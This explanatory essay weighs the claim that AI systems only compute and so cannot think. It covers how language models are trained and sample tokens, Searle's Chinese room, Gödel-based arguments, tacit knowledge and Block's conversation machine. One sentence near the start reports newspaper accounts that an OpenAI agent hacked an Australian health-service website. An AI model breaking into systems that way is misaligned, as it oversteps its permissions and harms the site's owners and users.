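# Do AI systems think, or only compute? The claim that they lack genuine intelligence

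## The claim, and how a language model produces an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that people use intelligence for, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or writing a program. Its best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a language model, a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. People have long disputed whether machines can be intelligent, and one common view is that chatbots are not, because they only compute. Computation means producing an output from an input by following definite steps that a machine could carry out. On this view, an intelligent being does something else: it thinks, remembers and creates tools.

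Jay Seitz, who draws on psychology and neuroscience, defends a broad version of the view in *Artificial Intelligence, Minds, and Brains* (2024). He argues that when people say a language model recalls or remembers something, the machine is "merely accessing information in its data stores". A program may "predict" which molecules will fit together as a drug, but it does so as mechanically as a clock strikes twelve at noon, and the biologists who use the program make the decisions. His reason is that to think is to be conscious of what one is thinking, from some point of view, and a pocket calculator that solves an equation has no such awareness.

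Norman Lewis makes a narrower complaint in spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), written after newspapers reported that an OpenAI "agent" had hacked an Australian health-service website. He writes that machines have no consciousness, understanding, desire or intention, and may never have them. In his view, what journalists call an AI's "goals" are success conditions that engineers specified. Lewis does not mind a chess player saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen, but he objects when people drop the "as if" and begin to use the metaphor to assume a philosophical conclusion that nobody has argued for.

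He borrows here from Emily Bender, a linguist, and Nanna Inie, who studies how people work with computers. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie argue that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, and that writers should say what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at". Their practical guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), mainly advises writers to describe what people build and use a system to do, treat people as the agents, and avoid flattering metaphors of cognition. The advice grew out of a study by Inie, Peter Zukerman and Bender. Glessmer's summary, *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”* (2026), lists some of the study's proposed replacements, including "probabilistic automation" for "artificial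 intelligence" and "automatic transcription" for "speech recognition". One reader of Hackaday's *How To Talk To A Machine Without Anthropomorphising It* (2026) objected that most of the replacements are either wrong or so general that they lose the meaning of the original.

Changing the vocabulary cannot settle either way whether AI systems think. Bender and Inie quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and so assumed what they had to show. He told them to call it G0034, a neutral name that leaves the question open, and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

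### The argument in numbered steps

Put together from several critics, the argument runs:

1. AI systems only compute.
2. The answers they compute are pre-determined.
3. Intelligence requires thinking, remembering and creating tools.
4. AI systems do none of these.

Therefore AI systems are not intelligent.

These critics do not all accept every part of the claim. The first premise has the widest support. When software "recognizes" a face, it compares pixels with a reference set and returns the most probable match. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* says of such software that "it is computing, as it was designed to do". Seitz agrees that machines only compute, but he allows that human thought may also result from processes that are computations of a kind. His objection is that a machine's computing produces nothing conscious.

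The second premise has different defenders. CounterPunch's *Why AI Doesn’t Think, Cannot Reason, Isn’t Intelligent* (2026) compares AI to a car aimed at a cliff with a stone on the gas pedal, and its writer says of programs he wrote himself, "The models did what I coded them to do." Amigo (2025) argues in *Natural Intelligence Creates Information; AI Processes It* that AI can only transform existing data according to predetermined rules. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because setting the rules in advance does not set the answers. The rules of long division existed before anyone chose the numbers to divide. Bender and Inie do not need the premise, and their term "probabilistic automation" is hard to reconcile with it. The idea is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace said that a computing engine can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", a remark that is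 the subject of The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*.

Seitz comes closest to the full argument on the third and fourth premises. He lists abilities that evolution gave to animals and humans, including planning, tool use and several kinds of memory, and finds none of them in existing AI. But he writes about using tools, whereas the premise requires creating them, and he acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence.

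The conclusion follows from (3) and (4) alone. If intelligence requires certain abilities and a system has none of them, the system is not intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. Premise (4) is stronger than the argument needs, because (3) makes each ability necessary, so lacking one would be enough. Anyone who disputes the conclusion must therefore either show that AI systems think, remember and create tools, or reject (3) as a definition of intelligence.

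Premises (1) and (2) are offered as reasons for (4), but each needs a further premise. A critic who argues from "it only computes" to "it does not think" must add that nothing which only computes can think. The computer scientist Peter Denning, for example, argues that much human know-how is tacit and that no machine can capture it. A critic who argues from "its answers are pre-determined" must add that giving an answer settled beforehand is not thinking. Refuting (2) would not show that the machines think, since nobody settles the throws of a die in advance and a die is not intelligent.

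A separate claim is that AI cannot progress unless it improves itself. The four premises don't imply this. Engineers could keep improving a system that has no intelligence, and an intelligent system might stay as it is. Lewis notes that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which helped to found AI research, already described machines that might "improve themselves". He counts "self-improvement", as used today, among the inflated terms.

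### From a question to an answer

Several of these premises are partly claims about machinery, so it helps to follow one question through it. Suppose someone types: *What is the capital of Australia?*

A small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. This question becomes about seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one for the question mark. The program would split a rare word into several tokens.

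The network turns each token number into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list. By the end, the list for the question mark also depends on "capital" and "Australia". (Seitz describes language models as recurrent networks, an older design, but his argument about consciousness does not depend on this mistake.) Each layer consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, and most of the multipliers are the model's parameters, of which large models have hundreds of billions or more. Premise (1) is true of the model in the sense that everything it does is arithmetic.

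Training sets the parameters. *How to outwit generative AI* describes the first stage, in which trainers show the model a text with its end cut off and have it predict what comes next. In practice, the model predicts one token at a time. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token, so a probability of 0.02 gives an error of about 3.9, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. A standard procedure calculates which direction each parameter would have to move to reduce the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats this with more text, over trillions of tokens. *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence* objects to calling this "learning", on the grounds that a model is fitted to data, and nobody would say that a cup had learned to hold the water poured into it. "Fitting" is a fair name for the procedure, but it leaves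 open what the fitted model can do with text it wasn't trained on.

After the last layer the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. Suppose the answer so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter. Their illustrative scores are 6 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne". With T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. With T = 2, they flatten to about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. As T approaches zero, the probability of "Canberra" approaches 1.

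A few lines of ordinary code then draw one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Critics often leave this step out. EPIC's *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, for example, states that language models "merely produce the most likely outputs". That is true only if the operator sets the temperature to zero. Otherwise the code sometimes draws a less likely token, which can change the wording of the answer or make it wrong. The code adds the chosen token to the end of the text, the network processes the lengthened text, and the code draws again. This repeats until the code draws a special token that marks the end of the answer.

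People decide much of this beforehand. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* stresses that they choose the training data, the objectives and the setting in which the output is used. But no programmer wrote the steps that lead from "Australia" to "Canberra", so the CounterPunch writer's experience with his own programs is a poor guide here. Developers wrote the code that trains and runs the network, but the parameters came out of the training. *How to outwit generative AI* clearly describes a further difference between training and use. During training, the model predicts the ending of a text whose real ending has been removed. When a user asks a question, the model also treats it as a text with a missing ending, though that ending never existed.

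### Rewards, reasoning traces and agents

After this first stage, the network only continues texts, so it may well follow a question about Australia with a question about New Zealand instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reward. In reward training, the model produces several answers to the same problem, and a procedure adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from human raters, from a second network that imitates the raters' preferences, or from a verifier, which is a check, such as a program test, that separates good outputs from bad ones.

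If the model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24 and three end in 408, the correct answer, the verifier gives those three a score of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.375. One common scheme weights each attempt by its distance from the average. Training then makes the tokens of the three correct attempts more probable, with a weight of 0.625, and those of the five failures less probable, with a weight of 0.375. Nobody has to write an example answer for the model to copy. In *The AI reasoning myth*, the opinion writer Gleb Lisikh calls language models supercharged autocomplete engines that predict each word "based only on patterns in the trillions of words they were trained on". This describes the first stage of training. After reward training, the model still gives a probability to each possible next token, but those probabilities reflect what has earned a reward as well as what people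 would have written.

Reward training of this sort has made reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, longer and more useful. For 17 × 24, a trace might contain 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. The model produces this text with the same sampling loop as before, but each intermediate result becomes part of the input for every later token, so the model doesn't have to get from the question to 408 in a single pass through its layers. Whether this deserves to be called reasoning is disputed. The name should not count as evidence, just as the name UNDERSTAND in McDermott's example does not show that a program understands.

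All of this text has to fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The window holds hundreds of thousands of tokens in many current models, and a million or more in some. It contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has added and the reasoning trace. A fact can affect the answer only if it is in the window or encoded in the parameters. Each new conversation starts with a new context window, but ordinary use does not change the parameters.

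An agent is a model run in a loop that lets it act, use software and see the results. If a user asks for the current weather in Canberra, the model's parameters cannot contain the answer, because training ended months ago. The model produces text in an agreed format that requests a web search. A program outside the model detects the request, runs the search and pastes the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. In the same way, an agent can run code it has written, read the error message and try again. It can also keep notes by saving a file, whose contents the program puts into a new context window days later.

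### The bare model and the whole system

The bare model is the network with its parameters. It takes in a text and returns probabilities, and other code draws from them, so strictly speaking the model does not answer questions. The whole system is everything a user deals with: the model, the sampling loop, the instructions, the search engine, the code runner and the stored notes. "AI systems" in the numbered premises could mean either. Bender herself makes a similar complaint in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that people use the term "artificial intelligence" as if it picked out a coherent set of technologies, when it does not.

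The choice between model and system does not affect (1), because both compute, but it does affect (2). Given the same text, a bare model returns the same probabilities, apart from small numerical variations in the hardware. The agent's report on the weather depends on what the search returns, which was not settled when training ended. The bare model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, which fits the critic's claim that AI does not remember. A system with a notes file does carry something over, whether or not "remembering" is the right word for it. The bare model can only produce text, but in a system that text may be a program that the agent saves and uses again next week.

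Lisikh rejects this way of counting. He argues that adding calculators, databases and retrieval systems to a language model improves the outputs without fixing the model's architecture. He is right that a search engine leaves the parameters unchanged, and his argument rightly implies that a correct product from a calculator is no evidence that the model can multiply. But critics should also keep the model and the system separate. A finding that the bare model lacks some ability does not show that the system lacks it, and the system is what people use and call intelligent. Seitz's remark about data stores has the reverse problem, because it fits a system that looks things up in a database but not a bare model. When asked for the capital of Australia, a bare model has only its parameters and the text in its context.

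## Whether computing rules out thinking

Premise (1), that AI systems only compute, is true of the bare model and of the system around it. Whether this tells us anything about thinking depends on what computing is. The standard definition comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and determines what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next.

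A machine with two working states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a row of 1s contains an even number of them. It starts in "even" at the left end, moves right, and changes state at every 1. At the first blank square it writes E or O, depending on its state, and stops. For the row 111 it goes from even to odd, back to even, then to odd again, and writes O.

Nobody has found a procedure of definite steps that no Turing machine could carry out, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. Turing also proved that no Turing machine can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A language model stays well within these limits, because a Turing machine could do everything the model does if it had a supply of random digits for the sampling step and an enormous amount of time.

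A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with an output. Multiplication, for example, pairs 17 and 24 with 408. A procedure is a way of getting from the input to the output, and one function usually has many. Someone can get 408 by adding twenty-four 17s, adding 340 (17 × 20) and 68 (17 × 4), or looking it up in a printed table.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give this difference a mathematical form. They first treat two internal states of a system as equivalent if the system would give the same outputs from either one for every possible series of later inputs. Once all equivalent states are merged, any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour reduce to the same structure. A system that works out its answers then looks no different from a lookup table, which stores an answer for each question. Kanai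 and Ma think this description leaves out too much to decide whether a system is conscious. They would add how the system's internal parts respond when disturbed, which depends on the procedure and on the machinery that carries it out.

### The computational theory of mind

The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a kind of computation, and that anything that carries out the right computation thinks, whatever it is made of. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the theory its best-known form in the 1960s. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, retrace his reasoning to attack it. Engineers can build the same Turing machine from gears or from transistors, and animals with very different bodies can be in the same psychological state, such as pain. In both cases, a state is identified by its role, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to. Putnam concluded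 that psychological states are states of a Turing machine, because this best explained the parallel. He had given up the theory by 1988.

Critics of the view that a machine could think by computing can deny that any computation could produce everything that human thought produces, or they can grant this and deny that the machine producing it would be thinking. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) treats whether cognition is computable as the original question of AI research. He writes that this research will fail only if someone shows that an essential aspect of cognition is not computable, and he knows of no generally accepted argument for this, except possibly in the case of consciousness. The lack of a refutation doesn't prove that cognition is computable, and Rapaport says that AI in this sense has not yet succeeded. He also says that "cognition" is a vague word, which makes the question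 harder to settle.

### The missing premise

With its missing premise put in, the argument from computing to not thinking runs:

1. Everything this system does is computing.
2. No thinking is computing.
3. Therefore nothing this system does is thinking.

The second line is the denial of the computational theory of mind. Critics who leave it unstated assume an answer to the disputed question.

Seitz's example of a pocket calculator, which nearly everyone agrees does not think, shows only that some computing is not thinking. The chemical reactions in a candle flame do not amount to thinking either, but nobody concludes that no chemical reactions do, since that would raise the problem of how brains think. Defenders of the computational theory can agree that the calculator does not think because they hold that only certain computations amount to thinking, and the calculator's are not among them.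 Seitz's own reason is that the calculator lacks awareness, which would also exclude an unaware machine that did not compute, but not a computer that was aware.

Some of the premise's appeal may come from ordinary usage. Rapaport points out that the Oxford English Dictionary gives "performed without thought" as one sense of "mechanical", and that a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary describes machines as unintelligent. But if machines are unthinking by definition, we cannot know that a computer is a machine until we know whether it thinks, so the premise still needs an argument.

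### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known one appeared in 1980 in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing. He matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that the people outside take the replies for those of a native speaker. The argument can be set out like this:

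1. The man in the room does what a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
4. Therefore running the program is not enough.

Defenders of the systems reply reject (3). They say that the man is only one part of the system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes would understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still understand no Chinese. Defenders say that this begs the question, because they never claimed that the man would understand, and two sets of abilities in one head need not have access to each other.

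The intuition behind (2) is sound, but picturing a man with a book makes it easy to underestimate the system. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. This slowness suggests that our sense of what the room could or could not understand is not based on experience of anything like it, though it does not prove that the room understands.

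According to the robot reply, the room fails to understand because nothing connects its symbols to the world. If the program were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, "hamburger" would have some link to hamburgers. Bishop and Nasuto report Searle's response that this "tacitly concedes that cognition is not solely a matter of formal symbol manipulation", and that the camera would only give the man more symbols to handle. They support him with an analysis by Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, the program works on the numbers, and motors turn the results into movement, so the program handles only numbers. A defender of the robot reply can answer that a brain handles only nerve impulses, and that both the numbers and the impulses get their meaning from the whole chain of causes that starts with the hamburger.

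Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that AI systems don't think. Searle thought that machines could think, and that brains were such machines. He was arguing against the idea that a system could think solely because it ran the right program. Chrisley, whose objection Bishop and Nasuto discuss, illustrates the logic with a racing car. Driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, since one also needs a skilled driver and a good pit crew, but it doesn't follow that a McLaren cannot win or that the car contributes nothing. Similarly, computing might be a necessary part of some combination that is enough for thinking. To conclude that AI systems do not think, a critic must also say what else is necessary and show that AI systems lack it.

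### Computation as description, and the appeal to metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto first argue that computation is only a description that an observer applies to a physical system. For example, an electronic gate might output 5 volts when both its inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts stands for "true", the same gate, physically unchanged, computes OR, because the output is true when at least one input is. In a more drastic version from Putnam's later work, an observer with a clever enough mapping can read the successive states of any object, even a rock, as the steps of any computation. Bishop concludes that if the right computation were enough for consciousness, rocks would be conscious, which is absurd.

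The example of the rock depends on a very loose definition of carrying out a computation. An observer can pair the rock's states over one afternoon with the moves of a chess program, but the pairing doesn't show what the rock would have done if the opponent had moved a different piece. Kanai and Ma therefore require the match to hold across the whole range of inputs, and each matched state to affect what the system does when someone disturbs it. The gate is a better example, because both readings of it hold for every input. But swapping the labels doesn't change which voltages cause which, and a defender of the computational theory can say that this causal pattern is what matters. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge in a footnote that the number of consistent readings falls as a system becomes more complicated.

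They reply to Kanai that "the right causal organisation" is still an abstract type, and that some observer must decide which systems belong to it. This is true, but it applies equally to their own candidate, metabolism. They hold that consciousness depends on metabolism because a living cell continually makes and repairs its own parts, and so has something at stake. On their view, hunger matters to a body in a way that a low-battery signal does not matter to a laptop. But classing a bacterium and a whale together as self-maintaining also picks out an abstract type. They say that they claim only that each instance of consciousness is identical with some physical process, but they still need to say what those processes have in common.

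The other main argument that AI systems only compute is Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Its proponents argue that a program that models a thinker is not a thinker, just as a weather program models pressure and rain without being a storm. But some simulations do what they simulate. A program that simulates an adding machine, for example, really does add. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like raining or more like adding, and the storm example doesn't settle that.

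Bishop and Nasuto also cite a robot controlled by living rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The robot showed no sign of agency, which they take as evidence that tissue without a metabolising body is not enough. But neurons in a dish also lack nearly all the organisation of a brain, so the experiment does not show whether the lack of a body or the lack of organisation explains the result.

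The paper is mostly about consciousness. It concludes that computation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for the instantiation of mind", but extending its argument from experience to thinking in general requires a further premise, such as Seitz's view that thinking requires consciousness. Without that premise, a critic would have to explain why checking a proof requires a feeling like hunger. Bishop and Nasuto leave open the possibility that something non-biological could be conscious if it had the right physical organisation.

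### Gödel's theorem

Searle, Bishop and Nasuto could grant that a computer might match everything a person does. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that it cannot, because mathematicians can do something that no computation can. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued the same.

They started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take a formal system F, which consists of axioms and mechanical rules of proof, and suppose that it is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent it does not prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true. The argument then runs:

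1. If a person's mind were a computer, some formal system F would prove exactly the mathematical truths that the person can come to know.
2. The person can come to know that F's sentence G is true.
3. F cannot prove G.
4. Therefore the person's mind is not F, and the same reasoning works for every other F.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, calls (2) the problematic premise. The reasoning in the last paragraph establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. By a second theorem of Gödel's, F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but F in this argument has to contain everything the person could ever prove. Nobody has written down such a system or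 checked its consistency, and people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. If we assume our own consistency rather than know it, we have no advantage over F. A computer can also prove the Gödel sentence of a weaker system by using a stronger one, much as a mathematician does.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "This formula cannot be consistently asserted by J. R. Lucas." Other people can see that the sentence is true and say so, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. This limitation evidently does not prevent Lucas from thinking.

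Even if (2) were true, it would show only that some human mathematical insight is not computing, which is much weaker than the premise that no thinking is computing. Simon makes a similar point about practical life: we could know every Gödel sentence and still get around in the world by purely computational means. A child who never hears of Gödel can also reason about everyday things, such as where the biscuits are kept.

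### Systems too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith look for the limit in physics. They distinguish what they call logic systems, whose behaviour a mathematical model can predict, from complex systems, for which no such model exists. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is a logic system. A complex system takes in energy from outside, depends heavily on its context, may change the range of states it can be in, and often magnifies tiny differences in its starting state. Organisms and most of their environment are complex in this sense.

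Simon reconstructs two arguments from the book. One concerns coping:

1. No computer model can predict certain complex systems reliably.
2. People cope in a world full of such systems.
3. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by modelling some of those systems reliably.
4. Therefore our brains are not computers.

He grants (1) for the sake of argument and objects that the argument works only if "cope" means two things at once. If it means doing as well as someone who had reliable models, (2) is false, because people don't do that well. For example, nobody knows today whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now. If it means something more modest, such as owning an umbrella, (2) is true but (3) is false, since a computer could also manage that without a reliable model.

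The other argument is that brains are not computers, because if they were, some computer could emulate one, and brains are too complex for any computer to emulate accurately enough. Simon finds this argument ambiguous too, since "emulating a brain" can mean emulating a particular brain or emulating a brain of that kind. If two copies of one chatbot are asked the same question at a temperature above zero, their answers may diverge after a few words, so one copy's answer can't be used to predict the other's. Yet both are computers running the same program. Failure to match a particular brain event by event would therefore not show that the brain is not a computer. It also would not prevent anyone from building a system of the same general kind, one that behaves as some person might.

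Landgrebe and Smith replied that the coping argument was Simon's, not theirs, and agreed that it was flawed. Their own argument is that engineers can't build a device to a specification without a mathematical model that predicts what the device will do. No such model exists for complex systems, they argue, so nobody can engineer one, and a program doesn't become a complex system because its output resembles that of one in some respects. They add that people can produce intelligence without mathematics by having children.

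Language models cast doubt on the first step of this argument. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe capabilities that researchers failed to predict from a model's training objective, data and architecture. Developers produced these abilities without a theory that predicted them, by training the network and seeing what it could do. Landgrebe and Smith don't count these abilities as intelligence because they hold that a trained model is a fixed formula that can respond only to what its training material covers. But that is a claim about how models deal with unfamiliar problems, so the way to settle it is to test them on such problems, not to appeal to thermodynamics.

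### Skills that nobody can write down

Peter Denning's argument, in *Turing's Mistake* (2026), starts from tacit knowledge, which is what people know but cannot put into words. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes him on a violinist who plays beautifully and cannot tell a pupil how. Denning includes common sense, perception and feeling, dealings with other people, and culture under the same heading. His argument has roughly three premises:

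1. A computer can work only with what has a physical encoding, such as bits.
2. Nobody knows how to encode tacit knowledge.
3. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.

He concludes that digital computers will not reach human-level intelligence. To support (2), he cites Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write common sense down as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries and still fell short of what experts know.

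Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write down their common sense. It is weaker evidence about machines that learn from examples, because nobody has to write common sense down for them. English speakers say "a lovely little old clock" and not "an old little lovely clock", though few of them could state the rule. A language model learns the order from text by people who follow it. Its parameters physically encode the pattern, as (1) requires, but they acquire it through training and not from a written rule.

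Driving is a harder test because it is a bodily skill. Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can spell out as explicit instructions. Dreyfus may well have been right that the skills can't be spelled out, but Rapaport lists driving among the things that AI systems now do.

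A system that learns from examples can learn a skill only if the skill leaves traces in its data, and even a large amount of writing about the violin does not record the pressure of the bow. A robot with sensors could collect some of that information. Denning answers that a robot that imitated a violinist would still not grasp how the musician feels, because it has no biological body. This may be right, but it shifts the argument from skilled performance to feeling. He also expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own that humans cannot read, and he writes that a machine's "ways of thinking and problem-solving look alien to us". If machines can have tacit knowledge, the fact that knowledge is tacit does not prevent a computer from having it. The remaining argument is that machines will lack *human* tacit knowledge, but a creature could lack that and still think.

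### "Just" arithmetic, or "just" prediction

Denning also says that language models "only manipulate words". Other critics say that a model is just multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), or just predicting the next token. By adding "just" to a true description, they argue that there is nothing more to describe. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways this argument might work. The description might already explain everything the model does, which would make talk of thoughts superfluous. Or it might rule thoughts out, because a system with that mechanism or history could not have any.

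To show that thoughts are superfluous, the critic must show that explaining a model's output by its computations competes with explaining it by its thoughts. Explanations at two levels often don't compete. Suppose Anna picks up an umbrella. A physiologist could in principle trace the movement of her arm back through nerve signals, and a friend could say that she expects rain. Most people accept both explanations. Some philosophers see a conflict, because if the nerve signals are enough to move the arm, there seems to be nothing left for the belief to cause. But that reasoning applies to Anna as well as to language models, so, as Grzankowski and colleagues argue, the critic must either accept that it debunks human minds too or explain why the two levels conflict only in the machine.

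The low-level description is also a poor guide to what a model can do. A network produces gibberish before training, when its parameters are random, and may write a working program afterward, yet it multiplies the same number of matrices in both cases. So we cannot tell whether a system reasons from the fact that it multiplies matrices, just as we cannot tell whether a mathematician is working or having a seizure from the fact that her neurons are firing. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly argue that the arithmetic gives no grounds for predicting one output over another, because it fits any output. The hypothesis that a model can keep track of what other people believe does give such grounds, since it implies success on further tests, and it may turn out false. The rival hypothesis, that the model only matches surface patterns, can be tested in the same way, and both are compatible with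 the arithmetic.

"Predicting the next token" is an equally broad description. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to supply the conclusion of a syllogism, though it might do so by remembering the phrase. Keller and Eisenmann argue that the description seems narrow because people mistakenly assume that a simple training objective can produce only simple processing. They point out that evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce complicated abilities, but not that any particular model has them.

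Arguments that a model cannot understand because of its history depend on an assumption about what understanding requires. Bender and three co-authors argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, partly because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might still learn to represent what readers want, particularly when developers train it on human preferences, and that it is very hard to prove it hasn't. They respond similarly to the claim that minds require bodies, noting that language models have no bodies but that cognitive scientists disagree about whether a mind needs one.

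Descriptions of a system at different levels need not exclude each other. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A computer sorting a list of names is also comparing numbers and switching voltages. The voltages determine what the machine does, but it is still sorting. However, a higher-level description isn't automatically true. A pocket calculator also switches voltages, but it doesn't think at any level of description. Whether a higher-level description fits a particular system has to be investigated.

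Both papers concede a good deal to the sceptics. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that one low-level explanation competes with the mental one. When a model writes that it is in pain, the many human reports of pain in its training text plausibly explain the sentence completely, so the sentence is no evidence of pain. They urge caution about consciousness generally and defend only a modest position. On some plausible accounts, a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right causal role, and models may have beliefs in that sense. They argue that even if those accounts are wrong about human belief, a model that satisfied them would still have a mental state, though one less rich than human belief. A critic can fairly ask why such a state should count as mental.

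Keller and Eisenmann agree that people have good reasons to doubt whether models really understand, and they report tests in which small changes to a familiar puzzle made a model fail. They object to treating cognition as all or nothing, as if one failure proved that a model lacks an ability. They also acknowledge that researchers can see little of the middle level, the procedure. In one case, researchers traced how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it first identified Texas and then used that to identify Austin. So far, such methods work only for some prompts and some parts of a model.

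## Whether models store answers or work them out

Premise (2), that the answers of AI systems are pre-determined, is partly a claim about how they produce answers. On the simplest reading, the answer to a question was stored before anyone asked it, and the system only retrieves it, as someone might look up 17 × 24 in a printed table. Such a system could exist for a short list of questions, and a well-known thought experiment extends the idea to all conversation.

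### Block's conversation machine

In the Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some people have since defined intelligence as the ability to pass such a test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues against the most careful version of this definition he can construct, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

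Block's counterexample relies on the number of possible hour-long typed conversations being finite, since people can type only so many sentences in an hour and English has a finite number of words. He imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types the fourth sentence. Because it searches for the whole conversation so far, it can even answer "What did I just ask you?"

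Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it counts as intelligent by the definition. When it makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of for exactly that conversation. He compares it to someone called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block concludes that even knowing everything a system would do in any situation does not settle whether it is intelligent, because that also depends on how the system produces its behaviour.

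Critics of AI can use this argument only against systems that work like Block's machine. Block rejects the idea that a designed machine can only display its designers' intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he writes, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is. He says the string-searching machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but he doesn't define it more exactly.

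Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences an hour. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each remark the judge might make, but if half of the hundred sentences are the judge's, this still leaves about 10^750 conversations, far too many to store. Block argues that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too.

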